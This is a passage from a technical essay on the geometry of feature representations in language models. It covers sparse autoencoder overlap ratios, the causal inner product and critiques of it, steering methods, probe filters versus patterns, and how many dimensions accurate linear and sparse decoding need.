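| Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model (10 layers) | 1.0038–1.0065 |

The random sets were almost exactly at the minimum, and every published matrix was further from it than the random set of the same shape. A ratio near 1 is therefore not evidence that training found an efficient arrangement. If anything, training made the directions less evenly spread, and the effect varied a lot between layers. In Qwen3-8B, the ratio was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer. The number of directions hardly mattered. For one layer of Pythia-160m, the ratio stayed at about 1.07 as the number of directions per dimension rose from 5.3 to 85.3.

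The unevenness could come from the sparse autoencoders themselves, whatever they are trained on. The table's last row compares sparse autoencoders that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained in the same way on the language model SmolLM2-135M and on a copy with random weights. The ratio was higher for the real model in all ten layers, so most of the unevenness there came from what the model had learned. This is good evidence, but it comes from a single pair of models. The smallest excess among the 40 published matrices, 0.55%, is also no larger than some of those from the random copy. And a decoder can contain directions that never become active on real data, which affect the ratio even though they make no difference to the model.

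Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks, most with twice as many features as dimensions, and the results show that one set of directions can be better than another for detecting features even when their ratios are almost equal. In 200 dimensions, networks trained to minimise the fourth power of their errors had ratios of about 1.0002, and random directions had 1.0049, so both were close to the minimum. Yet in the trained networks, a linear rule with a threshold could detect every feature on every input with up to about eight features active, compared with about six for the random directions. Networks trained on squared error did far worse, with ratios between 18 and 33, largely because some of their feature vectors were much shorter than others. In these networks, the worst-placed feature could not be detected on some inputs with only two features active.

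## Does a language model have a correct inner product?

We need to choose an M to measure how much two features overlap. The dot product is the usual choice, and researchers have proposed others for language models, but none is correct for every purpose. A model's training objective does not depend on the angles between its vectors, although parts of its architecture do, and every proposal requires an extra assumption about what the angles should mean.

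### Training does not fix one

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its last layer produces an activation vector h for the context, and the model holds an output vector u_y for each token y. The softmax function turns their dot products into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(h · u_y) / (sum over all tokens y′ of exp(h · u_y′))

Park and colleagues point out that we can multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A, and every h by the inverse transpose of A, without changing any probability. The two matrices cancel:

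(A^−T h) · (A u_y) = h^T A^−1 A u_y = h · u_y

Adding the same vector to every output vector makes no difference either, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

Suppose u_queen − u_king = (1, 0) and u_roi − u_king = (1, 1), where "roi" is French for "king". The cosine between these differences is 0.71. If A sends (x, y) to (x − y, y), the differences become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. The inverse transpose of A sends the context vector (2, 1) to (2, 3). Its dot products with the two differences are 2 and 3 both before and after the change, so the odds of "queen" over "king" and of "roi" over "king" stay the same.

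The training objective depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it cannot favour either version, but the training procedure might. Park and colleagues suggest that the starting weights, or some implicit effect of training, may favour output vectors that vary about equally in all directions. A penalty on large weights would also distinguish the two versions. The angles in a trained model may therefore partly reflect how its developers trained it.

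Cain found the same freedom in digit and image classifiers, changing their cosines without changing their predictions. On average, only about eight of an input's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same in each network. When Cain used a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the nearest neighbour changed for 37% of the images.

Algebra guarantees that such a change leaves the predictions the same. How much the cosines change depends on the matrix that Cain chose, so it is not a property of the classifier.

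### What normalisation rules out in a transformer

In Cain's networks, a plain linear layer followed the activations. Today's language models are transformers, whose layers all read from and add to one activation vector, called the residual stream. A normalisation step comes before each read. Many models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain.

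Leaving the gains aside, RMSNorm turns h into √d h/|h|, where |h| is the ordinary length of h. A layer with weights W then computes √d Wh/|h|. Suppose we replace h with Ah and W with cWA^−1, for some positive constant c. The layer now computes √d Wh × c/|Ah|. This equals the original for every h only if |Ah| = c|h|, so A must be a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform scaling. All of these leave cosines unchanged. *ARO* (2026) describes how to rotate every matrix connected to the residual stream together without changing the model's function. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) adds the uniform scaling.

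Keeping the gains as separate numbers restricts the choice further. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that the only rotations or reflections that then remain are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. The proof requires any two coordinates to have different gains in at least one normalisation step, which was true of all five public models that Sweeney checked. However, folding the gains into the weights that follow them restores all the rotations without changing the model's function.

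LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so fewer rotations can be made without changing the model's output. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite a LayerNorm model in RMSNorm form, which makes any rotation possible again.

Cain's freedom therefore mostly disappears in the residual stream of a transformer, but it survives elsewhere. After the final RMSNorm, we can multiply one coordinate's gain by 10 and divide the same coordinate of every output vector by 10. The predictions stay the same, but the cosines between output vectors change. (This does not work in models that reuse their output vectors as input vectors, unless we adjust the rest of the model to match.)

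Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, leaves more freedom. It compares a query vector with a key vector by their dot product. Yao and colleagues note that, as with the softmax, we can multiply all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose without changing these dot products. A common way of encoding word positions reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. Two models can therefore compute the same function but have different cosines between their keys. KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines, could discard different tokens in the two models.

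RMSNorm uses the dot product to calculate the length of the residual stream vector h. But this length sets only the overall scale of the next layer's input, so its use does not imply that features which vary independently should be orthogonal under the dot product.

### Which operations need an inner product

Yao and colleagues propose that any claim about a representation should specify which coordinate changes would leave it true. These changes form a group, meaning that each can be undone by another in the group, and any two made in succession are equivalent to a single change in the group. The group must include every change that the architecture permits without altering the model's function. Otherwise, the claim could be true of one copy of a model and false of another that behaves identically. The claim should also specify the kind of vector involved (such as a reading or writing direction),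 the procedure that produced it, and the property claimed.

Many common operations work under any invertible change of coordinates and need no inner product:

| Operation | Inner product needed |
|---|---|
| Reading a feature with a fixed probe | None |
| Adding a fixed vector | None |
| Subtracting one average activation vector from another | None |
| Checking whether one direction is a combination of others | None |
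| Measuring a cosine or testing orthogonality | Yes, but its overall scale does not matter |
| Finding the directions of greatest variance | Yes, but its overall scale does not matter |
| Removing a direction by orthogonal projection | Yes, but its overall scale does not matter |
| Comparing lengths across models or layers | Yes, including its scale |
| Steering with a probe's own vector | Yes, including its scale |

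Removing a feature by projection can go wrong even in the two-dimensional example with cats and happiness. The vector h = (3, 1) has a cat value of 2 and a happiness value of 1. The usual method of removing happiness subtracts the orthogonal projection of h onto a_happy = (1, 1), which is (2, 2). This leaves (1, −1), which has a happiness value of −1 instead of 0. The dot product of h with a_happy includes some of the cat value, so the method subtracts too much.

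If we also have a reading direction, we can subtract (b_happy · h) a_happy instead. With b_happy = (0, 1), we subtract (1, 1) and are left with (2, 0), which has a cat value of 2 and a happiness value of 0. This method needs no inner product, only a reading direction and a writing direction whose dot product is 1.

Steering doesn't require an inner product either, until someone has to decide how much of a vector to add. Yao and colleagues compare two methods that obtain steering vectors by subtracting activations. Contrastive Activation Addition rescales the vectors for different behaviours to a common length, while Activation Addition keeps their measured lengths. The same steering coefficient can therefore add a different amount in each method.

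One objection is that researchers usually study one trained model, and its angles are facts about that model even if an equivalent model would have different ones. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must first show that the same angles recur across training runs.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose an inner product based on what the concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language (English or French) are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English versus French is not causally separable from English versus Russian, because no word can be both French and Russian.

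They give each two-valued concept W a reading direction b_W and a writing direction a_W. The reading direction is the shared direction of differences such as u_queen − u_king and u_woman − u_man. The dot product of b_W with h gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king", up to a positive factor. Adding a_W to h raises these odds but leaves the odds for every causally separable concept Z unchanged. This means that

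a_W · b_W > 0 and a_W · b_Z = 0

A causal inner product is one that makes the reading directions of all causally separable concepts orthogonal, so that b_W^T M b_Z = 0.

Any such M turns reading directions into writing directions. The vector M b_W has a positive dot product with b_W and a dot product of zero with each b_Z, as a_W must. If there are d − 1 such concepts Z, and their reading directions and b_W are linearly independent, only one direction meets these conditions. M b_W is then a_W, up to its length. (The M in earlier examples applied to writing directions and turned them into reading directions. Here M applies to output vectors, so the conversion runs the other way, and the matching inner product for context vectors uses M^−1.)

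To find M, Park and colleagues also assume that learning that a token drawn at random from the vocabulary is French gives almost no information about its gender. In symbols, a_W · u and a_Z · u are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, so a_W^T C a_Z = 0, where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together.

Now take d concepts that are all causally separable from one another and have linearly independent reading directions. Scale these directions to length 1 under M and make them the columns of a matrix B. The derivation has three steps:

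1. The directions are orthogonal and have length 1, so B^T M B = I. Therefore M^−1 = B B^T.
2. The writing directions are the columns of MB. Because they are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, B^T M C M B is a diagonal matrix, V.
3. B^T M equals B^−1, so C = B V B^T.

The d diagonal entries of V are the variances of the d concepts' values over the vocabulary. Park and colleagues have no principle that determines them, and they set them all to 1. Then C = B B^T = M^−1. If u and v are each a difference between two output vectors, their causal inner product is

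u^T C^−1 v

The free choice of V affects the angles of other concepts, though not which way the d writing directions point. Suppose two separable concepts have reading directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third concept has (1, 1). If M is diagonal with entries 1 and 1, the third concept has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others. If the entries are 9 and 1, its cosines with the first and second concepts are 0.95 and 0.32. The separable concepts are orthogonal in both cases.

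Using C^−1 solves the problem with the softmax, because the causal inner product of two differences is the same in all these equivalent versions of the model. If we multiply every output vector by A, the differences u and v become Au and Av and the covariance C becomes ACA^T, so the inner product is (Au)^T (ACA^T)^−1 (Av) = u^T C^−1 v, as before. Adding one fixed vector to all the output vectors changes neither C nor the differences.

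This does not make it unique. C gives each token in the vocabulary equal weight, however rare it is. Weighting tokens by their frequency in ordinary text would produce a different inner product that is just as stable. Cain suggests another standard choice, based on the covariance of the activation vectors, and it need not agree with either of these.

### The LLaMA-2 experiments

Park and colleagues tested their inner product on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They chose 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender, capitalisation and pairs of languages. For each concept, they took 4 to 63 pairs of words, such as "accept" and "accepts", and averaged the differences between the two words' vectors.

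They first checked whether each concept has a consistent direction by leaving out one word pair at a time and comparing the difference between its two words with the average difference for the other pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs lined up with the average much better than random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

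Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. The larger overlaps were mainly within groups of related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts and the four language pairs. The ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, but it gave the concept of word frequency large overlaps with many others. In the smaller Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meanings.

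LLaMA-2 may be a poor model for distinguishing the two inner products. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, found that the output vectors of two LLaMA-2 chat models vary by similar amounts in most directions, so C is fairly close to a multiple of the identity matrix. They estimated directions for truthfulness and utility with both inner products and got nearly the same results. But in their method the inner product affects only the weights in a sum of activation differences, so the results were unlikely to differ much.

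Park and colleagues tested steering by adding α C^−1 b_W to the final context vector. Without steering, the most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding the gender direction with α = 0.1 changed it to "Queen", and at α = 0.4 "king" was no longer among the top five. Over 15 prompts, the gender direction raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" over "king".

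The second half of this result is not independent evidence that the inner product is correct. The log-odds of "King" over "king" are h · (u_King − u_king), so the steering changes them by exactly

α b_W^T C^−1 (u_King − u_king)

This is α times the causal inner product of the gender direction and one capitalisation pair. The experiment therefore measured the same near-orthogonality again.

The method also works only for concepts that single tokens can express. Nguyen and Leng give the example of truthfulness. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single token in it is false. A pair of tokens can also be ambiguous. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and playing-card rank.

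### More than d separable concepts

If n concepts are all causally separable from one another and n exceeds d, no causal inner product exists, for the reason given earlier. The difficulty arises even before we look for an inner product, because the reading directions satisfy an equation

c_1 b_1 + c_2 b_2 + … + c_n b_n = 0

in which some coefficient, say c_1, is not zero. Suppose a vector a has a dot product of zero with b_2, …, b_n. Taking the dot product of a with both sides leaves c_1 (a · b_1) = 0, so a · b_1 is also zero. Any vector that leaves the other concepts unchanged therefore leaves concept 1 unchanged too. Concept 1 has no writing direction of the kind that Park and colleagues define.

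The paper's count of free parameters shows how tight the limit is. M has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, and making d directions mutually orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 equations, which leaves d free numbers. One more separable concept adds d equations and leaves none. For typical directions, the only solution is then M = 0, which is not an inner product.

Park and colleagues do not discuss this case. They assume that a causal inner product exists and derive its form. Their 27 concepts are far fewer than LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, so the experiments do not test the limit. Park and colleagues could reply that few sets of concepts are fully separable by their definition. For instance, verb tense and the relation between a country and its capital apply to different words, so no words express the four combinations. This reply is weaker for features of whole texts. A text can be a question or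 not, be in French or not, and mention a dog or not, in any combination. If a model represents more than d such features, an inner product can at best make them all nearly orthogonal.

### Hierarchies, nonsense categories and whitening

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to categories such as "animal" and "bird" in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They represented each category by a vector and predicted that the step from a broad category to a narrower one, such as bird minus animal, is orthogonal to the vector for the broad category. They also predicted that the vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle. They found both patterns in Gemma, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

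Critics then ran the same code on categories that should not show these patterns. Five nonsense categories made of unrelated objects also looked orthogonal and formed simplices. Categories built from random, untrained output vectors did too. Words for joy had values near zero on the axis for sadness, where the critics expected negative values because the two emotions are opposites.

The explanation is that the causal inner product, which uses C^−1, is equivalent to whitening the output vectors (subtracting their average and multiplying by C^−1/2) and then taking ordinary dot products. Whitened vectors have the same variance in every direction, whatever they represent. If they also have equal lengths, they form a tight frame, the arrangement with the least possible total overlap. For a vocabulary and layer the size of LLaMA-2's, the root-mean-square cosine between tokens would then be about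 0.015, even if the tokens had no meaning.

With exactly d + 1 tokens whose output vectors do not all lie in a smaller flat subspace, whitening makes every pair of tokens exactly the same distance apart. The difference between two tokens is then exactly orthogonal to the difference between any two others. The hierarchical pattern is also exact if we represent a category by the average of its tokens. Let c be the average of k whitened tokens, and let g be one of them. By symmetry, c has the same dot product with each of the k tokens, and therefore with their average, which is c itself. So c · g = c · c, and c · (g − c) = 0. This holds for any grouping of the tokens, including a random one.

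Simplices are even weaker evidence. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In a space with thousands of dimensions, we should expect a few categories to form a simplex.

The result for joy and sadness is less damaging, because under this approach words outside a category should have a value near zero for it, and a word for joy is not a word for sadness. But an axis of this kind cannot represent two concepts as opposites, which limits its use for steering in both directions.

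Despite the critique, the earlier LLaMA-2 work's test with left-out word pairs is still good evidence that many concepts have consistent directions. Random vectors would fail that test, because one random difference does not help predict another. Near-orthogonality, however, cannot show that the inner product has captured how the concepts relate. Yao and colleagues see the dispute as a reason to specify the inner product in any claim about orthogonality, so that the two sides can argue about whether that choice is informative.

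### Overlaps that whitening does not explain

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept that whitening can produce near-orthogonality and focus on the pairs that deviate from it. They studied all 28 pairs of eight European languages, along with three other concepts, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

Some of the overlap follows from how Marinov and colleagues constructed the directions. If each language has its own vector, and these vectors are orthogonal and equally long, then English-to-French and French-to-German have a cosine of −0.5 because they share French. Pairs with no language in common have a cosine of 0, so the informative overlaps are those between such pairs. They found that these overlaps tend to follow linguistic similarity. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French texts from Spanish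 ones. Directions involving German overlapped with capitalisation, which makes sense because German capitalises all nouns. Steering along the language directions changed the odds of individual words but gave only limited control over the generated text.

Word statistics may also explain much of the hierarchical structure. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy appear near each other in text more often. They prove that if this tendency declines steadily with distance in the hierarchy, the main directions of variation among word vectors separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. In their example, one direction separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

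They found this order both in word2vec, a much simpler method of producing word vectors, and in Gemma's output vectors. A nonsense hierarchy should not produce this order, because its categories match no pattern in text. The hierarchical geometry is therefore real, but it need not involve exactly orthogonal directions or any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

Both studies concern single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the question to multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player, and to a model's middle layers.

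### A different inner product for each context

Three of the researchers behind the causal inner product now argue that no single inner product is enough. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, propose that two context vectors should count as close if they lead to similar predictions. They measure the difference between predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small step Δ away from h, the divergence is approximately

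½ Δ^T C_h Δ

where C_h is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with each token weighted by its predicted probability in that context. Around each h, C_h therefore acts as an inner product on context vectors, and it changes as the predictions change.

A probe with reading direction b then gives the steering step C_h^−1 b. When h = 0, every token is equally likely, so C_h equals C and the step is C^−1 b, as under the causal inner product. The older method is therefore correct by this standard in such a context. But in most real contexts, a few tokens have nearly all the probability, and C_h is very different from C.

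Park and colleagues (2026) also identify a flaw in the earlier steering test. Steering can leave the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged but still change both probabilities, by moving probability to or from unrelated words such as "friend". Their new method, dual steering, takes many small steps and recalculates C_h after each one. They prove that this changes the rest of the prediction as little as possible if the probe captures its concept perfectly and the concept's probabilities separate cleanly from everything else.

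They compared dual steering with adding the probe's vector, in the language model Gemma-3-4B and the image-and-text model MetaCLIP-2. Both methods produced the intended change, but dual steering disturbed other predictions less on all three of their measures. When they steered Gemma from verb forms such as "maintain" towards forms such as "maintains", adding the probe's vector gave a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way.

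Dual steering still relies partly on the ordinary dot product. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, C_h is close to zero in most directions and its inverse is numerically unusable. Park and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to C_h, which brings back the ordinary dot product in the directions where the predictions give no basis for choosing an inner product.

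Their derivation also applies only where a softmax acts directly on the vector, as it does at the output. Researchers usually steer in the middle layers, where a step's effect on the predictions depends on every later layer. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of those middle layers as an open problem.

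## What does overlap cost when a feature is read or changed?

Overlap makes readings less accurate because other active features add to the result. It also makes changes less precise because adding one feature to an activation vector shifts the readings of others. Both effects depend on the dot products between reading and writing directions and on which features are active together.

### Signal and interference

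If we write h as a sum of feature directions, the reading of feature i splits into two parts:

b_i · h = z_i (b_i · a_i) + sum over j ≠ i of z_j (b_i · a_j)

The first part is the signal, which equals z_i when b_i · a_i = 1. The second is the interference, which comes only from other active features. A feature j with a positive value raises the reading of feature i if b_i · a_j is positive and lowers it if negative.

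Suppose every writing direction has length 1 and we read each feature with its own writing direction. If at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, each interference term is at most the coherence μ in size, so the total is at most kμ. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions with a coherence of 0.117, the limit with 100 active features is 11.7, while the signal is at most 1. Even at a coherence of 1/64, the limit is 1.56.

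Interference this large occurs only if all the active features shift the reading the same way. When the directions are random, their contributions mostly cancel. Each dot product a_i · a_j averages 0 and its square averages 1/d, so the square of a sum of k such terms averages k/d. The typical interference is therefore √(k/d), or about 0.16 for k = 100 and d = 4,096. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) uses the same variance to bound how often the interference exceeds a given size.

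A typical error of 0.16 causes many false detections when there are a million readings. Suppose that 100 features have the value 1, the rest have the value 0, and we classify a feature as active when its reading exceeds 1/2. An inactive feature crosses that threshold when its interference is more than 3.2 times the typical size, which has a probability of about 0.0007. That gives nearly 700 false detections, far more than the 100 active features. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the false detections to about one but misses about five of the active features.

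### Two features on one axis

Shi and colleagues' example of two opposed features on one axis, where h = z_1 − z_2, shows how much depends on the decoder. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

The earlier decoder, which used only the sign of h, amounts to estimating z_1 by ReLU(h) and z_2 by ReLU(−h), where a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Shi and colleagues measure accuracy by R², the share of a feature's variance that the estimate explains. The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

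R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is about 0.99 when p is 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become sparser.

A linear estimate can explain at most half the variance of z_1, however sparse the features are. If each feature has variance v, then h has variance 2v and its covariance with z_1 is v, so the best linear estimate explains v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2 of the variance. That estimate is p + h/2. When p is 0.01, it gives 0.51 if only the first feature is active and −0.49 if only the second is, so it is off by 0.49 in both cases.

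The linear estimate can still be used to detect the first feature. It is above 1/2 exactly when the first feature is active and the second is not, so thresholding it at 1/2 makes the same mistakes as the ReLU. A low R² for a linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is absent.

The limit of 1/2 is a special case of a general result. Shi and colleagues show that if n features are uncorrelated and have equal variance v, the total squared error of any linear decoder is at least (n − d)v. This is because the table of dot products b_i · a_j has rank at most d, and any such table differs from the n-by-n identity matrix by a total squared error of at least n − d. On average, a linear decoder can therefore explain at most d/n of a feature's variance. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that limit is about 0.4%.

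The typical error of 0.16 is large compared with how much a sparse feature varies. A feature that is active on one input in 10,000 has a variance of only about 0.0001, while the interference has a mean square of 0.024. Always estimating zero would give a much smaller squared error, although it would never detect anything. Outputting 1 for readings above the threshold of 0.75 and 0 for readings below it raises R² to about 0.94. For sparse features, a nonlinear decoder helps mostly by suppressing small readings of inactive features.

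### Three directions at 120°

No decoder can recover information that h does not contain. Shi and colleagues' three directions, at 120° in a plane, represent features that are never negative. Because a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0, adding the same amount to all three feature values leaves h unchanged, so h is the same when all three features are equally active as when none is active.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) has the same h as a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3). The ambiguity disappears if at most two values can be positive. The directions divide the plane into three sectors, and the sector containing h determines which two features to use.

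The ReLU decoder does not make full use of this. If the first two features have values z_1 and z_2 and the third is inactive, the dot products of h with the three directions are

z_1 − z_2/2, z_2 − z_1/2 and −(z_1 + z_2)/2

The ReLU correctly sets the third value to zero but underestimates both active values. If z_2 is more than twice z_1, it also sets the first value to zero. A decoder that finds the right sector and solves for the two values avoids both errors.

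Decoding also depends on the restriction to positive values. If values could be negative, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) would give the same h, so no decoder could distinguish them, even though neither has more than two active features.

### Reading directions differ from writing directions

So far we have mostly read features with their own writing directions. With separate reading directions, as in the cat and happy example, only b_i · a_j matters, so the writing directions can overlap heavily.

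Garg and colleagues give an extreme construction. They start with nearly orthogonal unit vectors c_1, …, c_n and two further vectors, a* and b*, that are nearly orthogonal to all of these and to each other. Then they set

a_i = c_i + λa* and b_i = c_i + λb*

Here is a four-dimensional example with two features and λ = 3:

| Feature | Writing direction | Reading direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
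| 2 | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

The two writing directions have a cosine of 0.9, and so do the two reading directions. Each feature's reading and writing directions have a cosine of only 0.1 with each other. Yet b_1 · a_1 = b_2 · a_2 = 1 and b_1 · a_2 = b_2 · a_1 = 0. If z_1 = 2 and z_2 = 1, then h = (2, 1, 9, 0) and the readings are exactly 2 and 1.

Garg and colleagues' Proposition 9 extends this to many more features than dimensions. For any chosen tolerance, the writing directions can all be almost parallel to one another, as can the reading directions, and each feature's two directions can be almost orthogonal, while every reading stays accurate on inputs with at most k active features. The number of dimensions needed still grows as k² log n, as it does when each feature is read with its own writing direction, but the constant is much larger. In the readings, the overlaps between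 the c_i can grow by a factor of up to (1 + λ)², which is 16 for λ = 3, so the guarantee requires 16² = 256 times as many dimensions.

The construction also needs long vectors. In the example, every vector has length √10, although b_i · a_i is only 1. Proposition 11 shows that this is unavoidable. If no reading or writing direction is longer than γ, and every reading is within ε of the correct value, then

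cosine of a_i and b_i ≥ (1 − ε)/γ²

With γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this cosine is at least 0.99, and the proposition limits the cosine between two writing directions, or between two reading directions, to about 0.15. So when vectors are short and readings are accurate, a feature's writing and reading directions are almost the same, and different features are almost orthogonal.

Long vectors cause practical problems. A long reading direction amplifies any noise in h. A long component shared by all the writing directions can also take up most of h's length, so a normalisation step would shrink the part that distinguishes the features. These problems may make a network less likely to learn the extreme construction, but neither proposition establishes what trained networks do.

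### How a probe cancels interference

A fitted probe can read a concept along a different direction from the one it is written along. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the writing direction a pattern and the reading direction a filter, using terms from Haufe and colleagues (2014). The filter differs from the pattern so that it cancels other sources of variation.

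In the cat and happy example, suppose the two feature values are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The covariance matrix Σ of h is then a_cat a_cat^T + a_happy a_happy^T, which has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), the same matrix that turned a_cat into b_cat earlier. Fitting a least-squares probe for the cat feature therefore gives b_cat.

Conversely, multiplying a linear probe by Σ gives the corresponding pattern, though possibly with a different length, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes. In this example, Σ b_cat = (1, 0) = a_cat.

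The best probe does not always remove all the interference. Suppose each coordinate of h also contains independent noise with variance 1, and compare three probes that all respond correctly to the cat feature:

| Probe | Variance from happiness | Variance from noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a_cat = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b_cat = (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The last probe is the best because it reduces noise by allowing some interference. Its direction depends on the noise and the other feature as well as the cat feature.

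With more features than dimensions, some interference remains even without noise. The reading direction that minimises the sum of squared interference is

b_i = (A A^T)^−1 a_i / h_i

where h_i is the leverage of feature i, its approximate share of a dimension. Borobia and colleagues derive this by minimising b_i^T A A^T b_i subject to b_i · a_i = 1. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, A A^T is proportional to Σ, so a least-squares probe points the same way.

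A common way to estimate a feature's writing direction is to subtract the average activation without the feature from the average with it. This is reliable only if the other features are equally common in both groups. Suppose texts that mention cats have a happiness value 0.5 higher on average. The difference is then a_cat + 0.5 a_happy = (1.5, 0.5), and adding it to h makes a text happier as well as more about cats.

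A sparse autoencoder gives each feature an encoder direction, used to detect it, and a decoder direction, the pattern it adds to the reconstructed activations. The two directions coincide only if the dictionary is orthogonal. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* reports that a feature's encoder direction tilts away from features that often occur with it, while its decoder direction does not. It therefore recommends using the encoder to detect a feature and the decoder to specify a change.

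### How many dimensions accurate readings need

Garg and colleagues ask how large d must be for one fixed set of linear readings to work on every possible input with at most k active features. Each reading must be within ε of the correct value, and feature values lie between −1 and 1. The answer depends strongly on whether decoding has to be linear:

| Decoder | Dimensions, up to a constant factor |
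|---|---|
| Linear, enough | k² log n / ε² |
| Linear, necessary for a fixed ε | (k²/log k) log(n/k) |
| Sparse optimisation, enough | k log(n/k) |

In every row, n can grow exponentially with d if the number of active features, k, is fixed. The rows differ mainly in how d depends on k. When n is much larger than k, doubling k roughly doubles d in the last row but roughly quadruples it for a linear decoder.

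The lower bound requires ε to exceed √5 k^(3/2)/√n. With a million features and an error of 1/2, this allows at most 36 active features, so the theorem does not apply to the example with 100, although the kμ limit does.

If the coherence is at most ε/k, the interference is at most k × ε/k = ε. The coin-flip argument showed that directions with coherence μ exist once d is a few times log n/μ². Setting μ = ε/k makes this a few times k² log n/ε², so that many dimensions are enough.

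The lower bound is harder to prove because the reading directions may differ from the writing directions. The argument goes as follows:

1. Say that feature j strongly interferes with feature i if |b_i · a_j| exceeds ε/k. If 2k features did this to the same feature, at least k of them would have dot products with the same sign. Activating those k together would produce an error above ε, so every feature has fewer than 2k strong interferers.
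2. Draw a line between two features whenever either strongly interferes with the other. There are fewer than 2kn lines, so the average feature has fewer than 4k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, then guarantees a group of at least n/(4k + 1) features with no lines between them.
3. Within this group, the table of dot products b_i · a_j has diagonal entries close to 1 and no other entry larger than ε/k. By Alon's theorem, such a table must have a rank of at least about (k²/log k) log(n/k) for a fixed ε. Its rank is also at most d, so d must be at least this large.

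Applying Alon's theorem to all the features at once would show only that one pair interferes strongly. Finding many features that interfere with the same reading requires the second step.

Adding a threshold does not avoid the lower bound. Garg and colleagues prove that detecting yes-or-no features on every input with at most k active still needs about as many dimensions, provided that k is small enough compared with n. Applying a ReLU to each reading does not help either, because a function that never decreases cannot reverse the order of two readings. The ReLU did well on the two-feature axis because R² is an average and the failing input was rare, but under the theorem even a rare failing input counts as a failure.

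### Decoding by sparse optimisation

The decoder in the last row of the table comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a few linear measurements. The best-known method finds the list z′ that satisfies Az′ = h and has the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, this exactly recovers every list with at most k nonzero values.

Recovering the feature values exactly from h requires more than well-separated directions. If two different lists with k active features gave the same h, their difference would be a list with at most 2k nonzero values that A sends to zero. To rule this out for values of either sign, any 2k directions must be linearly independent, so d must be at least 2k. The usual guarantee requires a stronger property, restricted isometry, which means that A nearly preserves the length of every list with at most 2k nonzero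 values. Suitable random directions have this property with high probability once d is a large enough multiple of k log(n/k). The three directions at 120° do not have it for k = 2, because three directions in a plane are always linearly dependent.

A network's next layer cannot do this optimisation in one step, but Vompa points out that transformers can implement iterative versions over several layers. This would let them use features that a single linear reading cannot recover. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder computes one linear reading per feature and then applies a simple nonlinear function, so it could miss such features.

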